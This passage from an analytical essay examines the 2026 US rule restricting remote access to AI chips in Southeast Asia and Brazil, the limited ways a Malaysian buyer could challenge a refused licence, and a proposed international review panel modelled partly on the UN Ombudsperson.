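If the Malaysian company got its 1,000 chips, it could rent about three-quarters of them to a Chinese customer before crossing this limit. It could not avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two connected sites, because linked data centres count together, according to Morrison Foerster. The limit is far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train a leading model, but BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on rented chips, which takes fewer. It left out the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat.

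Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Many had good reason to think their business was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules. Morrison Foerster add that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. A company that relied on the old advice might therefore have to defend the access it has already provided, as well as change its plans.

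The rule also puts pressure on governments. A country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions, tougher licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS may also put the foreigners involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary does not cover how BIS would decide that a country tolerates evasion. Import restrictions could hurt Malaysian businesses that have nothing to do with AI chips, such as furniture makers, which gives Malaysia's government a strong reason to be strict with its data centres.

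BIS invited comments on the rule only once it was in force. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that issuing an "interim final" rule let the department skip much of the normal process, which US law allows for export controls. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS could soften the rule afterwards, but companies have to obey it in the meantime.

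BIS may not even be the office that companies need to persuade. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule, and Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

### The case for the November rule

The government had a serious reason to act. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Johnson puts Megaspeed's total deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and says some of those chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

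Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks with the processors missing. Megaspeed has also been building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, in southern Malaysia. A photograph of it accompanies *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

If even part of the allegation is true, controls on direct sales to China were failing badly. A regulator who cared only about global safety would also want to know where so many chips had gone, and might well have required licences in the same region. The refusal in the Malaysian case therefore looks more reasonable than it would on its own.

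Still, the evidence supports close checks on suspicious buyers better than it supports requiring licences for all but American-owned buyers in five countries. The Megaspeed allegations concern Southeast Asia, and the rule's summary gives no separate reason for including Brazil.

The rule's supporters in Congress were concerned with more than smuggling. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed a measure that would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). As in January, national security is hard to separate from national advantage, and neither is the same as the safety of people everywhere.

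### Agreement or caution?

The Southeast Asian governments responded politely. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws. It began talks with US officials about the details and with affected companies about the likely damage. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said Thailand was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects.

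On 13 November, before the rule came out, Malaysia announced that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country. Five days later its trade minister told data-centre operators to comply. Ang's report does not mention Brazil.

China responded much less politely. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). As the rule's target, China would object in any case, but it also has the leverage to do so. The suspension of the affiliates rule a year earlier had shown that its threats could work.

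Some of the Southeast Asian response probably reflects real agreement. No government wants its country used for smuggling, and both the Indonesian raid and Malaysia's own permit requirement came before the November rule. But these governments also had reasons to be careful. The interview in which Kirida discussed chips also covered the prospect of higher US tariffs, and a country trying to avoid tariffs has good reason not to start another quarrel. Singapore's carefully worded statement supports respect for other countries' laws but does not endorse this one.

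Reactions to the exemption for American-owned companies are a better test of what these governments think. A government could sincerely want to stop smuggling and still resent a rule that lets American competitors import chips more easily than local companies. Yet nobody complains about the exemption in the responses that Ang reports. That looks more like caution than agreement, although the responses cover only the first days and Singapore may have raised the matter privately.

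The governments probably keep up their checks both because they are persuaded and because they are intimidated. This would be easier to judge if the United States withdrew its threat of penalties and the checks continued anyway. A republican theorist would add that a government can be intimidated without anyone intending it, so American officials may sincerely believe that their partners are simply persuaded.

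### Discretion and domination

Frequent rule changes do not prove domination. Chips improve every year, smugglers find new routes, and American voters elected a new president during this period. A government that never revised its chip rules would be a worse regulator, and it could dominate foreign buyers just as much if it was free to revise the rules whenever it liked.

The United States never needed Malaysia's consent to change its chip rules. American officials announced a licence requirement for Malaysian buyers in January 2025, dropped it in May and imposed another in November 2026, and they could have done so whatever Malaysians told them in private. Other countries did influence some decisions, since China bargained for the suspension of the affiliates rule and allied protests may have helped to end the Diffusion Rule.

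These reversals also harm buyers. The Malaysian company's legal position changed three times in 22 months, while its chips would take years to pay for themselves. Even a company that expected approval today could not safely assume that the same rules would apply when it wanted to expand.

This is strong evidence that the United States has wide discretion over foreign buyers. It does not by itself establish domination, because American courts or Congress might give those buyers a way to challenge officials' decisions.

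We can learn less from the record about how well-meant compute oversight would work, because the United States has not really tried it. Officials who cared only about global safety would hardly have tied China's supply of H200s to the number sold in America. A defender of compute oversight can fairly say that these were the wrong policies and that better officials would choose better ones. But those officials would have the same agencies and legal powers, and judging by the June order, their successors could quickly change course.

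## How can those affected challenge a decision today?

Three parties might want to overturn the refusal to license the 1,000 chips: the exporter that applied, the Malaysian company that ordered them, and the Malaysian government. American procedures mostly serve the exporter. The Malaysian company can use some of them, but often only with the exporter's help, and its government has to negotiate.

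### The licence application

BIS must warn an applicant before it refuses a licence. Under its *Part 750*, the section of the US export regulations on licensing, BIS must send written notice within five days of deciding to refuse. The notice must include the legal basis for the refusal, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. It must also give the specific considerations behind the decision, but only as far as national security and foreign policy allow.

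The exporter then has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS announces a change of mind by the 45th day, the refusal becomes final. BIS normally has 90 days to settle an application or pass it to the President, so a slow case could run as follows:

90 days to decide + 5 days to send the notice + 45 days until the refusal is final = 140 days

It could also take longer, because some steps stop the 90-day clock, including background checks on the buyer.

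The Malaysian company is not the applicant, so BIS does not have to send it a notice. It may learn the reasons only if the exporter passes them on. It can help the application by accepting new conditions, such as a ban on certain customers, and BIS may pause the time limit on its review while the exporter gets the company's agreement. Malaysia's government can help by giving assurances about how the company will use the chips, if the United States asks for them. Even if BIS grants the licence, it can revoke it without notice.

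### An appeal to the head of BIS

Once the refusal is final, the exporter has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS. BIS's *Part 756* lets anyone "directly and adversely affected" appeal, and does not require them to be American or to have applied for the licence. The Malaysian company seems to qualify, though BIS could argue that the refusal affects it only indirectly, through the exporter.

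On paper this is the company's best option, because it could send in a full written case, ask for an informal hearing, and receive a written decision with reasons. But the Under Secretary can refuse the hearing and has no deadline beyond a "reasonable time". The Under Secretary also makes the final decision on an action by their own bureau, so the process is self-regulation by the standard of Lovett's 2010 book.

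The appeal procedure also excludes complaints about regulations. The company could argue that it is unlikely to divert chips to forbidden users, but it could not use the appeal to overturn the exemption for American-owned buyers.

The exporter knows the system better, but it might not bother to appeal. If chips are scarce, it can sell the same 1,000 to someone else, and it will want to stay on good terms with BIS for its next application.

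### Getting off the Entity List

The company would be worse off if the United States also put it on the Entity List, a risk that foreigners involved in evasion face under the November rule. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies are on the list. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. If all five departments take part, three can put the company on the list, and any one can block its removal.

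A listed company may ask for removal in writing. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a more recent copy of the rules, gives the committee 30 days to vote, unless its members all agree to wait. If one department blocks the removal, another can take the matter to a higher committee, which decides by majority, and eventually to the President. The company cannot do this itself, so it needs a department of the American government to do it. The committee's reply need only state the decision and that it is final, and the company cannot appeal to the Under Secretary.

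Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, finds that Entity List decisions often lack transparency and are long delayed. Moloney supports BIS's authority over the list, but wants the agency to give listed companies factual reasons and publish a more realistic timetable for removals.

One defence of the voting rule is that chips are hard to recover from a smuggler, so removing a guilty company from the list may do more damage than keeping an innocent one on it for another year. But the innocent company bears all the harm of that caution and has no vote. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* follows the same pattern for "validated end-users", foreign companies approved to receive specified goods without a licence for each order. The committee must agree unanimously to grant this status but can revoke it by majority vote.

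### Comments on a rule

The Malaysian company's strongest complaint is about the November rule, which exempts its American-owned competitors. Anyone may ask BIS to change a regulation at any time. The company, the exporter and the Malaysian government can also comment on this rule before the January deadline, but BIS can still leave it unchanged.

BIS's handling of the affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, suggests that comments carry little weight. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), BIS acknowledged that it had not considered the comments it had received and left them for later rule-making. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, again without seeking public comment first.

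Most American agencies have less freedom than this. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally requires them to publish a proposed rule, invite comments before it takes effect and explain the final version. It also lets people sue an agency, and requires judges to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Congress exempted export controls from both the rulemaking steps and this court review in 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) (*Administrative procedure*, 2024). BIS could therefore issue its January 2026 policy on H200s for China as a final rule, without inviting comments first.

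"Arbitrary" in the APA means roughly what it does in everyday speech, lacking adequate reasons, so APA review would not satisfy most republicans. Even so, the exporter could have an independent judge check whether BIS had any evidence.

The main exception to section 4821(a) covers penalties. If BIS fined the exporter for shipping the chips without a licence, the exporter would have a right to a formal hearing and ordinary court review, neither of which is available when BIS refuses a licence application.

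### What American courts still hear

Courts can still stop an agency from acting beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*). The leading case on export controls is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, decided in 2022 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for using forced labour, which Changji denies.

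Changji argued that Congress had created the list to deal with threats such as weapons programmes and terrorism, not human rights abuses. The statute mentions human rights, but in a different paragraph from the one that governs the list. The judges replied that the statute also lets the Secretary of Commerce take "any other action" necessary to carry it out, and that nothing in it clearly prohibits listing companies for such abuses. They concluded that Changji was unlikely to win and refused to suspend the listing while the case continued.

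To win this kind of case, a company has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Ordinary mistakes about the law or the facts are not enough. The D.C. Circuit compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It added that judges owe the government extra deference on foreign affairs and national security, and it doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers) when it only breaks its own regulations.

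That doubt matters for Lovett's test, which requires effective rules. Suppose BIS refused to license the 1,000 chips because it had confused the Malaysian company with a smuggler with a similar name. The Under Secretary could correct the mistake, but a court probably wouldn't. Even if BIS ignored its own published procedure, the exporter might have no case.

Later decisions have not made such claims much easier. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges, not agencies, should decide what ambiguous statutes mean. Moloney thinks this could threaten BIS's Entity List decisions, but that courts will probably still uphold them. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court repeated the football comparison and stressed how narrow *ultra vires* review is.

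When Congress allows ordinary judicial review, American courts can protect even a Chinese company in a national security case. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged the Defense Department's decision to put it on a list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act applied, and a judge blocked the decision after finding the department's evidence too weak. The department soon took Xiaomi off the list.

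The exporter could also bring a constitutional claim, for example that BIS had denied it a fair procedure. The Malaysian company would find this harder, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

### Checks inside the American government

BIS's discretion is limited. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any licence application, and a department that recommends refusal must state its reasons and their legal basis. If the departments disagree, they can take the dispute up through three committees to the President. The exporter can present information in person to the lowest of these committees. These checks should protect the exporter fairly well from one careless or hostile official.

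The departments all serve the United States, though. The State Department might argue that a refusal would damage relations with Malaysia, which could help the company. But it would do so for America's sake, and could drop the argument once it wanted something else from Malaysia.

Congress has more power, since it could repeal section 4821(a) or rewrite the whole statute. The U.S. Code also requires the President to notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations. Foreign governments have no right to such notice. Members of Congress answer to American voters, and the members most interested in chips have often wanted stricter controls. Morrison Foerster describes predictions of intense congressional oversight before the November rule, amid worries about chips reaching China.

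American companies lobby as well, and their interests sometimes match the buyer's. Chip designers want to sell chips, and the industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the government dropped it. American cloud companies have less reason to help, because the exemption gives them an advantage over Malaysian competitors.

### Diplomacy

The Malaysian government has become more assertive since its first response to the November rule. On 18 November it was still asking Washington to clarify the rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word of the requirements. By 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was complaining that officials could hardly enforce the rule without proper records of who was buying chips. He had asked the United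 States for the buyers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

On the same day, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, made the first clear objection to the way the rule treats different investors. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that he accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. On 6 December, the newspaper's *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he had later told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, which could include harm to tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister.

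This is closer to the straight talk that Pettit hopes for than the polite statements of November were. Diplomacy can also challenge the rule itself, which the appeal to the Under Secretary cannot. But American officials don't have to answer Malaysia by any deadline or give reasons for their answer. And if Malaysia has some bargaining power, it will probably use it for the whole industry before using it for one company's 1,000 chips.

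### The World Trade Organization

Malaysia could not easily sue the United States. American courts treat the US government as immune from such claims unless it consents. The International Court of Justice would also need American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, have already agreed to have their disputes judged there. Only governments can bring a case, so the company would have to persuade Malaysia to act. Malaysia could argue that WTO rules generally forbid export restrictions other than duties and taxes, and that the United States has singled out five countries even though members must treat one another equally.

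China brought a complaint of this kind, known as DS615, in December 2022, two months after the first major chip controls. It began with consultations, in which the two governments try to settle the matter themselves. After 60 days China could have asked for a panel of judges, but it does not appear to have done so.

One reason may be the security exception. WTO rules let a member take steps that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security, in circumstances including war and other international emergencies. The United States holds that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, and it told China that the WTO cannot review security matters.

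In 2019 a WTO panel decided that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the member claiming a security defence is acting in good faith. It then accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on goods passing through its territory from Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. A panel might take the danger from advanced chips more seriously than the danger from imported steel, so Malaysia could not be confident of winning a case over chips.

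Even a win might achieve nothing, because the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body and is not bound by the panel's ruling until the appeal is over. The United States has blocked appointments to that body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so an appeal postpones the ruling indefinitely. The United States appealed in this way after losing the steel cases. Some members have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, but the United States has not joined it.

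### A court in the Netherlands

States can impose security controls and still let courts review them. In the Netherlands, an exporter such as ASML that is refused a licence can file an objection with the government within six weeks. If that fails, it can go to an administrative court, which can annul the refusal and make the government decide again. Judges give ministers wide discretion on foreign policy and can examine secret evidence in private, but they can check the facts, the government's reasons and whether it followed its own rules.

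Dutch courts have also heard a case that human rights and development organisations brought to protect people abroad. In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the decision belonged to the minister, but ordered the minister to reassess the export licence within six weeks. The organisations wanted fewer exports, so the case would not directly help a buyer who had been refused chips.

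A foreign buyer might not be able to challenge a decision in the Dutch administrative court. Dutch law requires a direct interest in the decision, and judges often turn away people whose only interest comes from a contract with the applicant. The Malaysian company's interest seems to be of this kind. It might have a better chance of being heard under the American appeal procedure, which is open to anyone directly affected.

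### Scoring the routes

The table rates each route by the four tests of arbitrary power, applying the theorists' ideas roughly. The ratings reflect what each route offers people in Malaysia, except that the rules column also counts protection for the exporter.

| Route | Who can use it | Interests | Control | Rules | Reasons and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the Under Secretary | Exporter; probably the company | No | No | Weak, because BIS reviews itself | Partial |
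| Entity List removal | The listed company | No | No | Weak | Very weak |
| Comments | Anyone | No | No | No | Weak, because BIS need not answer |
| American courts | Exporter; sometimes the company | No | No | Only for flagrant breaches of statute | Very weak |
| Diplomacy | Malaysian government | Partial, depending on leverage | Weak | No | Partial |
| WTO | Malaysian government | Partial | Partial, because members agreed the rules jointly | Strong in theory, weak in practice | Partial |
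| Dutch courts, for comparison | Exporter; perhaps not a foreign buyer | No | No | Strong | Strong for the exporter |

The gap is widest on control, and it is wider for the rule than for the refusal. The Malaysian company can at least ask the Under Secretary to correct a mistake BIS has made about it. But if BIS has applied the November rule correctly, the company needs a different rule, and nobody outside the American government can make BIS write one. A Dutch-style court would not change that, because its judges would enforce the same rule.

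## What rights of challenge and appeal would be needed?

Pettit's theory requires that people subject to a power be able to contest how others use it, but it doesn't list the procedural rights chip buyers would need. One way to derive them is to imagine removing each right and ask what officials could then do at will.

### What each right takes away from officials

Without advance notice, a buyer may learn of a decision only once it is final, when it is much harder to change. Under American procedure, officials already warn the exporter before a refusal, but not the company that ordered the chips.

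If officials do not have to give reasons, they can act for purposes the rules do not allow, such as protecting an American competitor, and say they are protecting security. Requiring reasons also reduces intimidation. The managers who turned away a start-up with Chinese investors were guessing at what BIS would dislike. If BIS had published the reasons for its earlier refusals, with trade secrets removed, the managers could have checked them instead.

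A legitimate reason can still be false of a particular company. Giving the company a summary of the evidence prevents the supplying state from deciding on facts that nobody can test. The company can answer a specific claim such as "one of your directors shipped servers to Shenzhen in 2024", perhaps by showing that the shipper was someone else with the same name, but it can do little to answer "we think you may divert the chips".

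A hearing makes officials listen to the people affected before they decide. A written exchange would be enough for most orders. The buyer's government should also be heard, because it can speak for patients and pupils who would have used the computing power and can offer things the company cannot, such as customs inspections.

If the buyer had only these four rights, BIS could hear its case and still refuse. So the buyer also needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal and whom the supplier state cannot dismiss. A reviewer who can only advise leaves the buyer dependent on officials' willingness to take advice. If the state can dismiss the reviewer, fear of losing the job may influence the rulings, which is intimidation of the reviewer in Pettit's sense.

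Officials could still get their way by delaying a decision, because chips lose value quickly and a year's delay may hurt a data centre about as much as a refusal. Deadlines remove that power only if missing one has a consequence. Automatic approval would be risky, since smugglers would benefit whenever the office was overworked. It would be safer to send late cases straight to the reviewer. Interim supply, meaning some computing power while the case is pending, would also reduce the pressure on companies. A company that is losing customers every week might otherwise accept almost any condition to get its chips sooner.

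The least obvious right is compensation for a wrongful refusal. Pettit thinks a power of interference is greatest when its holder can use it "at no cost, with no difficulty" and without opposition. A successful appeal cannot give the company back the months it has lost, so without compensation the supplier state loses nothing by a baseless refusal. But if every reversal led to a payment, officials might approve dangerous orders to protect their budget. Compensation should therefore cover only clear errors, such as ignoring published criteria or refusing to look at the buyer's reply.

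### How Kadi changed the UN terrorist list

The United Nations created a security power without rights of appeal and later had to add them. A committee of the Security Council keeps a list of people and organisations that it associates with Al-Qaida or Islamic State. Every country must freeze the assets of those listed, bar them from entry and deny them arms. In the early years nobody on the list could appeal. The committee removed a name only if a government took up the case and all fifteen members agreed.

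The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets within days. Kadi denied supporting terrorism, and nobody showed him any evidence that he had. He sued, and in September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU had violated his property rights, his right to be heard and his right to have a court review the freeze. The court had no authority over the Security Council, so his UN listing stood, but it annulled the EU regulation that enforced the listing against him.

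European governments now might have to disobey either the Security Council or their own court. In December 2009 the Council created the office of the Ombudsperson, a reviewer whom people on the list can petition directly. At first the Ombudsperson had little power, because the committee still had to agree unanimously to remove a name. A lower EU court pointed this out in September 2010, when it ruled for Kadi a second time. In June 2011 the Council gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force. The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, after he had petitioned the Ombudsperson.

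Several governments had complained for years that the list was unfair. The Council made its biggest concessions to them once courts outside its control could stop European states from carrying out its orders. A republican would not be surprised by this, but it is discouraging for chip buyers, because no foreign court currently has similar power over BIS.

### How a petition proceeds

The Ombudsperson spends four to six months collecting information from governments and then two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, normally including an interview in person. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a full report with a recommendation. The dates of one successful case, that of Yassine Chekkouri, come from the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024):

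| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | The office sends the petition to the committee |
| 23 December 2023 | Information-gathering ends |
| 23 April 2024 | The Ombudsperson submits the report |
| 21 June 2024 | The Ombudsperson presents it to the committee |
| 23 August 2024 | The committee removes Chekkouri from the list |
| 6 September 2024 | Chekkouri receives formal notice and a redacted copy of the report |

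The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, and does not review the committee's original decision. Once a petitioner has responded, governments that want to keep the name on the list are expected to offer more than the original summary of reasons. This test is simple and saves the committee some embarrassment. It would not be enough for chips, because a reviewer who never asks whether a refusal was wrong when officials made it has no basis for awarding compensation.

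Secret evidence goes to the Ombudsperson but not to the petitioner. The office has 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified information, but governments can decline to help. In the two cases the office completed between late March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply. Since June 2024, petitioners have had a right to a copy of the report after the decision, whether they win or lose, with redactions only for security. Before that, they got a summary.

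The EU's highest court was stricter in its final ruling for Kadi, in July 2013. It required judges to check whether the authorities have good security reasons for withholding evidence from the person concerned. If they don't and still withhold the evidence, the judges decide the case without it. If the reasons are good, the judges may accept a summary, but they must consider how far the secrecy weakens the evidence.

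### When a recommendation takes effect

If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays there. The committee decided Case 106, for example, on the day it heard the presentation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it. A single member can therefore ensure removal by refusing to agree. On the US Entity List, by contrast, a single department can keep a company listed by opposing its removal.

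The Security Council can also override the Ombudsperson. Any member of the committee can refer the case to the full Council, which has a further 60 days to decide. The sanctions continue in the meantime, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) could probably keep them in place by vetoing their removal. Nobody used either override in the first ten years after the 2011 reform, perhaps because it would have been embarrassing. That restraint is encouraging, but by Pettit's test a permanent member still has power over the petitioner even if it chooses not to use its veto.

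The United Nations' *Доклад Канцелярии Омбудсмена* (2025), the Russian edition of the office's next report, gives the latest full count, from March 2025. The office had accepted 112 petitions since it opened. The committee had decided 105 of them through the full process, granting 72 and denying 33. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) reports seven more removals on 21 May 2026. These may not all have come from petitions, because the committee can also remove names without a petition to the Ombudsperson.

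By the March 2025 count, more than two-thirds of the petitioners had won, a high rate for people whom the Security Council had linked to terrorism. The rate has fallen since the first 84 decisions, in which the United Nations (2021) counted 62 successes, or 74%. Only 10 of the next 21 petitioners won. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, but the totals alone are not enough to establish this.

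### How independent is the Ombudsperson?

The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson after consulting the committee whose listings the Ombudsperson reviews, as Malay Mail (2022) reported when Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was appointed. The office also depends on the Security Council renewing its mandate, which currently runs to 17 June 2027.

In the 2024 report Malanjum wrote that the office still lacked full autonomy and that its underlying structural problems remained unsolved. He also reminded governments not to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards a particular result. By March 2025 his consultancy contract had become more precarious, because it depended on approval of the budget. The United Nations had also failed to provide funds in time for a trip to interview a petitioner, so Malanjum had to cancel the interview and ask the committee for two more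 months. He eventually made the trip.

Malanjum could have stayed until February 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), but in March 2025 he gave notice that he would resign from 1 October that year. His report to the Council gives no reason, so it would be wrong to treat the resignation as a protest. The post had already stood empty for almost a year after August 2017, and there is no deputy to take over. A reviewer of chip decisions would need a fixed term, a secure budget and a successor who takes over automatically, all of which Malanjum lacked. Otherwise a state that could not dismiss the reviewer could get much the same result by cutting the travel budget or leaving the post vacant.

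### Challenging the rule itself

The Ombudsperson can ask whether Chekkouri belongs on the list, but not whether the Security Council should use different criteria. Even the 2008 judgment in *Kadi* annulled the regulation only for Kadi and one other claimant on the list. An appeal of this kind would not remove the exemption for American-owned buyers, which is the Malaysian company's strongest complaint.

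Letting companies challenge the rule as well would not be enough, because a company represents only itself and would probably drop its case in return for an exemption. Many people with a stake in the rule will never apply for a licence. They include Malaysian pupils who might have had an AI tutor, and people anywhere who would be harmed by a dangerous model, whose safety no data-centre company has the authority to bargain over.

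States do have some claim to speak for these people, at least if they represent them. Pettit holds that international arrangements must give states and peoples "effective standing" against arbitrary outside power. He also advises weaker states to join forces instead of relying entirely on international bodies, which stronger states may influence too much. This suggests letting the states affected by a chip rule challenge it jointly. The governments of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could then object to the exemption together, each with less fear of being singled out for punishment. If they won, the result would apply to every buyer.

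The reviewer should be able to suspend the unfair part of a rule and send it back for revision, but not write a new one. Otherwise a few appointed judges would be making policy on dangerous AI for everyone. The challenging states should not have a veto over the new version either, for the same reason that a single buyer should not.

### An appeal process for the Malaysian case

Suppose the supplier and buyer states set up a review panel of seven judges and technical experts. The suppliers and the buyers each appoint three members, and those six choose the chair. Members serve one six-year term, and only their colleagues can dismiss them, and only for serious misconduct. If either group fails to fill a vacancy within 60 days, the remaining members fill it, so no state can disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Exporters fund the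 panel directly through a small levy on licensed sales.

In this version of the Malaysian case, BIS has a secret report that one of the company's customers is a front for a Chinese AI developer.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March 2027 | BIS tells the exporter, the company and the Malaysian government that it intends to refuse, and summarises its suspicion |
| 20 | 21 March | The company replies with its customer list and an offer to accept inspections |
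| 30 | 31 March | BIS refuses the licence |
| 45 | 15 April | The company appeals to the panel |
| 60 | 30 April | The panel decides on interim supply |
| 120 | 29 June | The panel holds a hearing, partly in private |
| 150 | 29 July | The panel gives its decision, with reasons |
| 180 | 28 August | The decision takes effect unless the states override it |

In the interim, the panel lets the company rent computing power equal to 300 H200s from a nearby American-owned data centre. The company can use it only for hospitals and other customers whom the panel's staff have checked. In the private part of the hearing, a security-cleared advocate sees the secret report and argues against it on the company's behalf. British courts use a similar arrangement in national security cases.

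The outcome depends on the evidence. If the secret report has confused two companies with similar names, BIS should discover this from the customer list and approve the order by 31 March, without an appeal. If the suspicion is sound but concerns only one customer, the panel could order BIS to grant the licence on condition that the company drops that customer and admits inspectors. The chips would then ship after 28 August. If the evidence shows that the company itself is working with the Chinese developer, the panel upholds the refusal and the rented capacity ends.

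Now suppose that the report was a case of mistaken identity and BIS never looked at the company's reply. This is a clear error, so the company can claim compensation. By the invented figures used earlier, its chips would earn $30 million over three years:

$30 million ÷ 1,095 days × 150 days of delay ≈ $4.1 million

That is an upper limit, because the panel would subtract whatever the company earned from its rented capacity and would allow for the company still being able to use the chips later.

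A majority of the supplier states and a majority of the buyer states would both have to vote before 28 August to override the panel. The United States could not restore the refusal alone, and the buyer states could not on their own force an approval that the panel had rejected.

The company takes its complaint about the exemption to its government instead. Suppose the five governments challenge the rule on 1 April 2027 and the panel has six months to decide. On 1 October it finds that the United States has given no good reason to favour American-owned buyers who file certain reports over other buyers willing to file the same ones. The United States then has until 1 April 2028 to give a better reason or offer the exemption to both groups. A wider exemption would come too late for the company's first 1,000 chips, but it could help with the next order.

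### Secrets, leaks and rich companies

Smugglers might appeal just to find out what BIS knows. Even a careful summary can give away a source, for instance if only one employee could have known about a certain customer. The cleared advocate helps, because they can test the evidence without revealing it. The Ombudsperson's 22 arrangements also suggest that many governments will show secrets to an outside reviewer they trust. But American agencies might well refuse to share intelligence with a panel that included foreign appointees.

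If the agencies refused to share their evidence and the panel found their security reasons inadequate, the rule from Kadi's last case would exclude that evidence. A dangerous buyer might then get its chips. For an order large enough to train a leading model, it would be reasonable to let the decision to refuse the chips stand for, say, six months while the agencies looked for evidence they could share. The company would suffer for the agencies' secrecy during that time, so this is a real concession to the objection.

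Delay is not a great danger, because the refusal stays in force during the appeal and the disputed chips stay with the exporter. The risk comes from the chips rented out as interim supply. Their owner can cut off access in minutes, whereas shipped chips could disappear. The amount of computing is also small. Renting 300 chips for the 120 days from 30 April to 28 August gives 36,000 chip-days. If training a leading model took 20,000 chips for 90 days, it would need 1.8 million chip-days, fifty times as many. A customer could still misuse 300 chips to run a model that someone else had trained, so the panel's staff would check the customers.

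Emergency orders need faster review. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models affected foreign customers for 19 days, so a 180-day appeal would have been useless to them. Officials should be able to act before the panel rules in such cases, but the order should lapse after 14 days unless the panel confirms it. Under that rule, the panel would have had to rule on the Anthropic order by 26 June.

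The objection about rich companies is probably correct as a prediction. Large exporters and cloud companies have lawyers and place many orders, while a small university may not know that it can appeal. The UN's experience supports this concern only in part. Petitioners had lawyers in 64 of the first 111 cases, so many applied without one, and the UN does not require strict compliance with formal rules. However, Malanjum thought that so few people might have applied because they did not know about the office.

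A simple form, free legal help and a faster procedure for small orders would make the panel more useful to poorer buyers. If the panel published its decisions, these buyers could also rely on points that richer companies had already won. The greater danger is that rich companies would use repeated appeals to weaken a good safety rule. Allowing only states to challenge the rule makes this harder, although a company may still lobby its government to bring a challenge.

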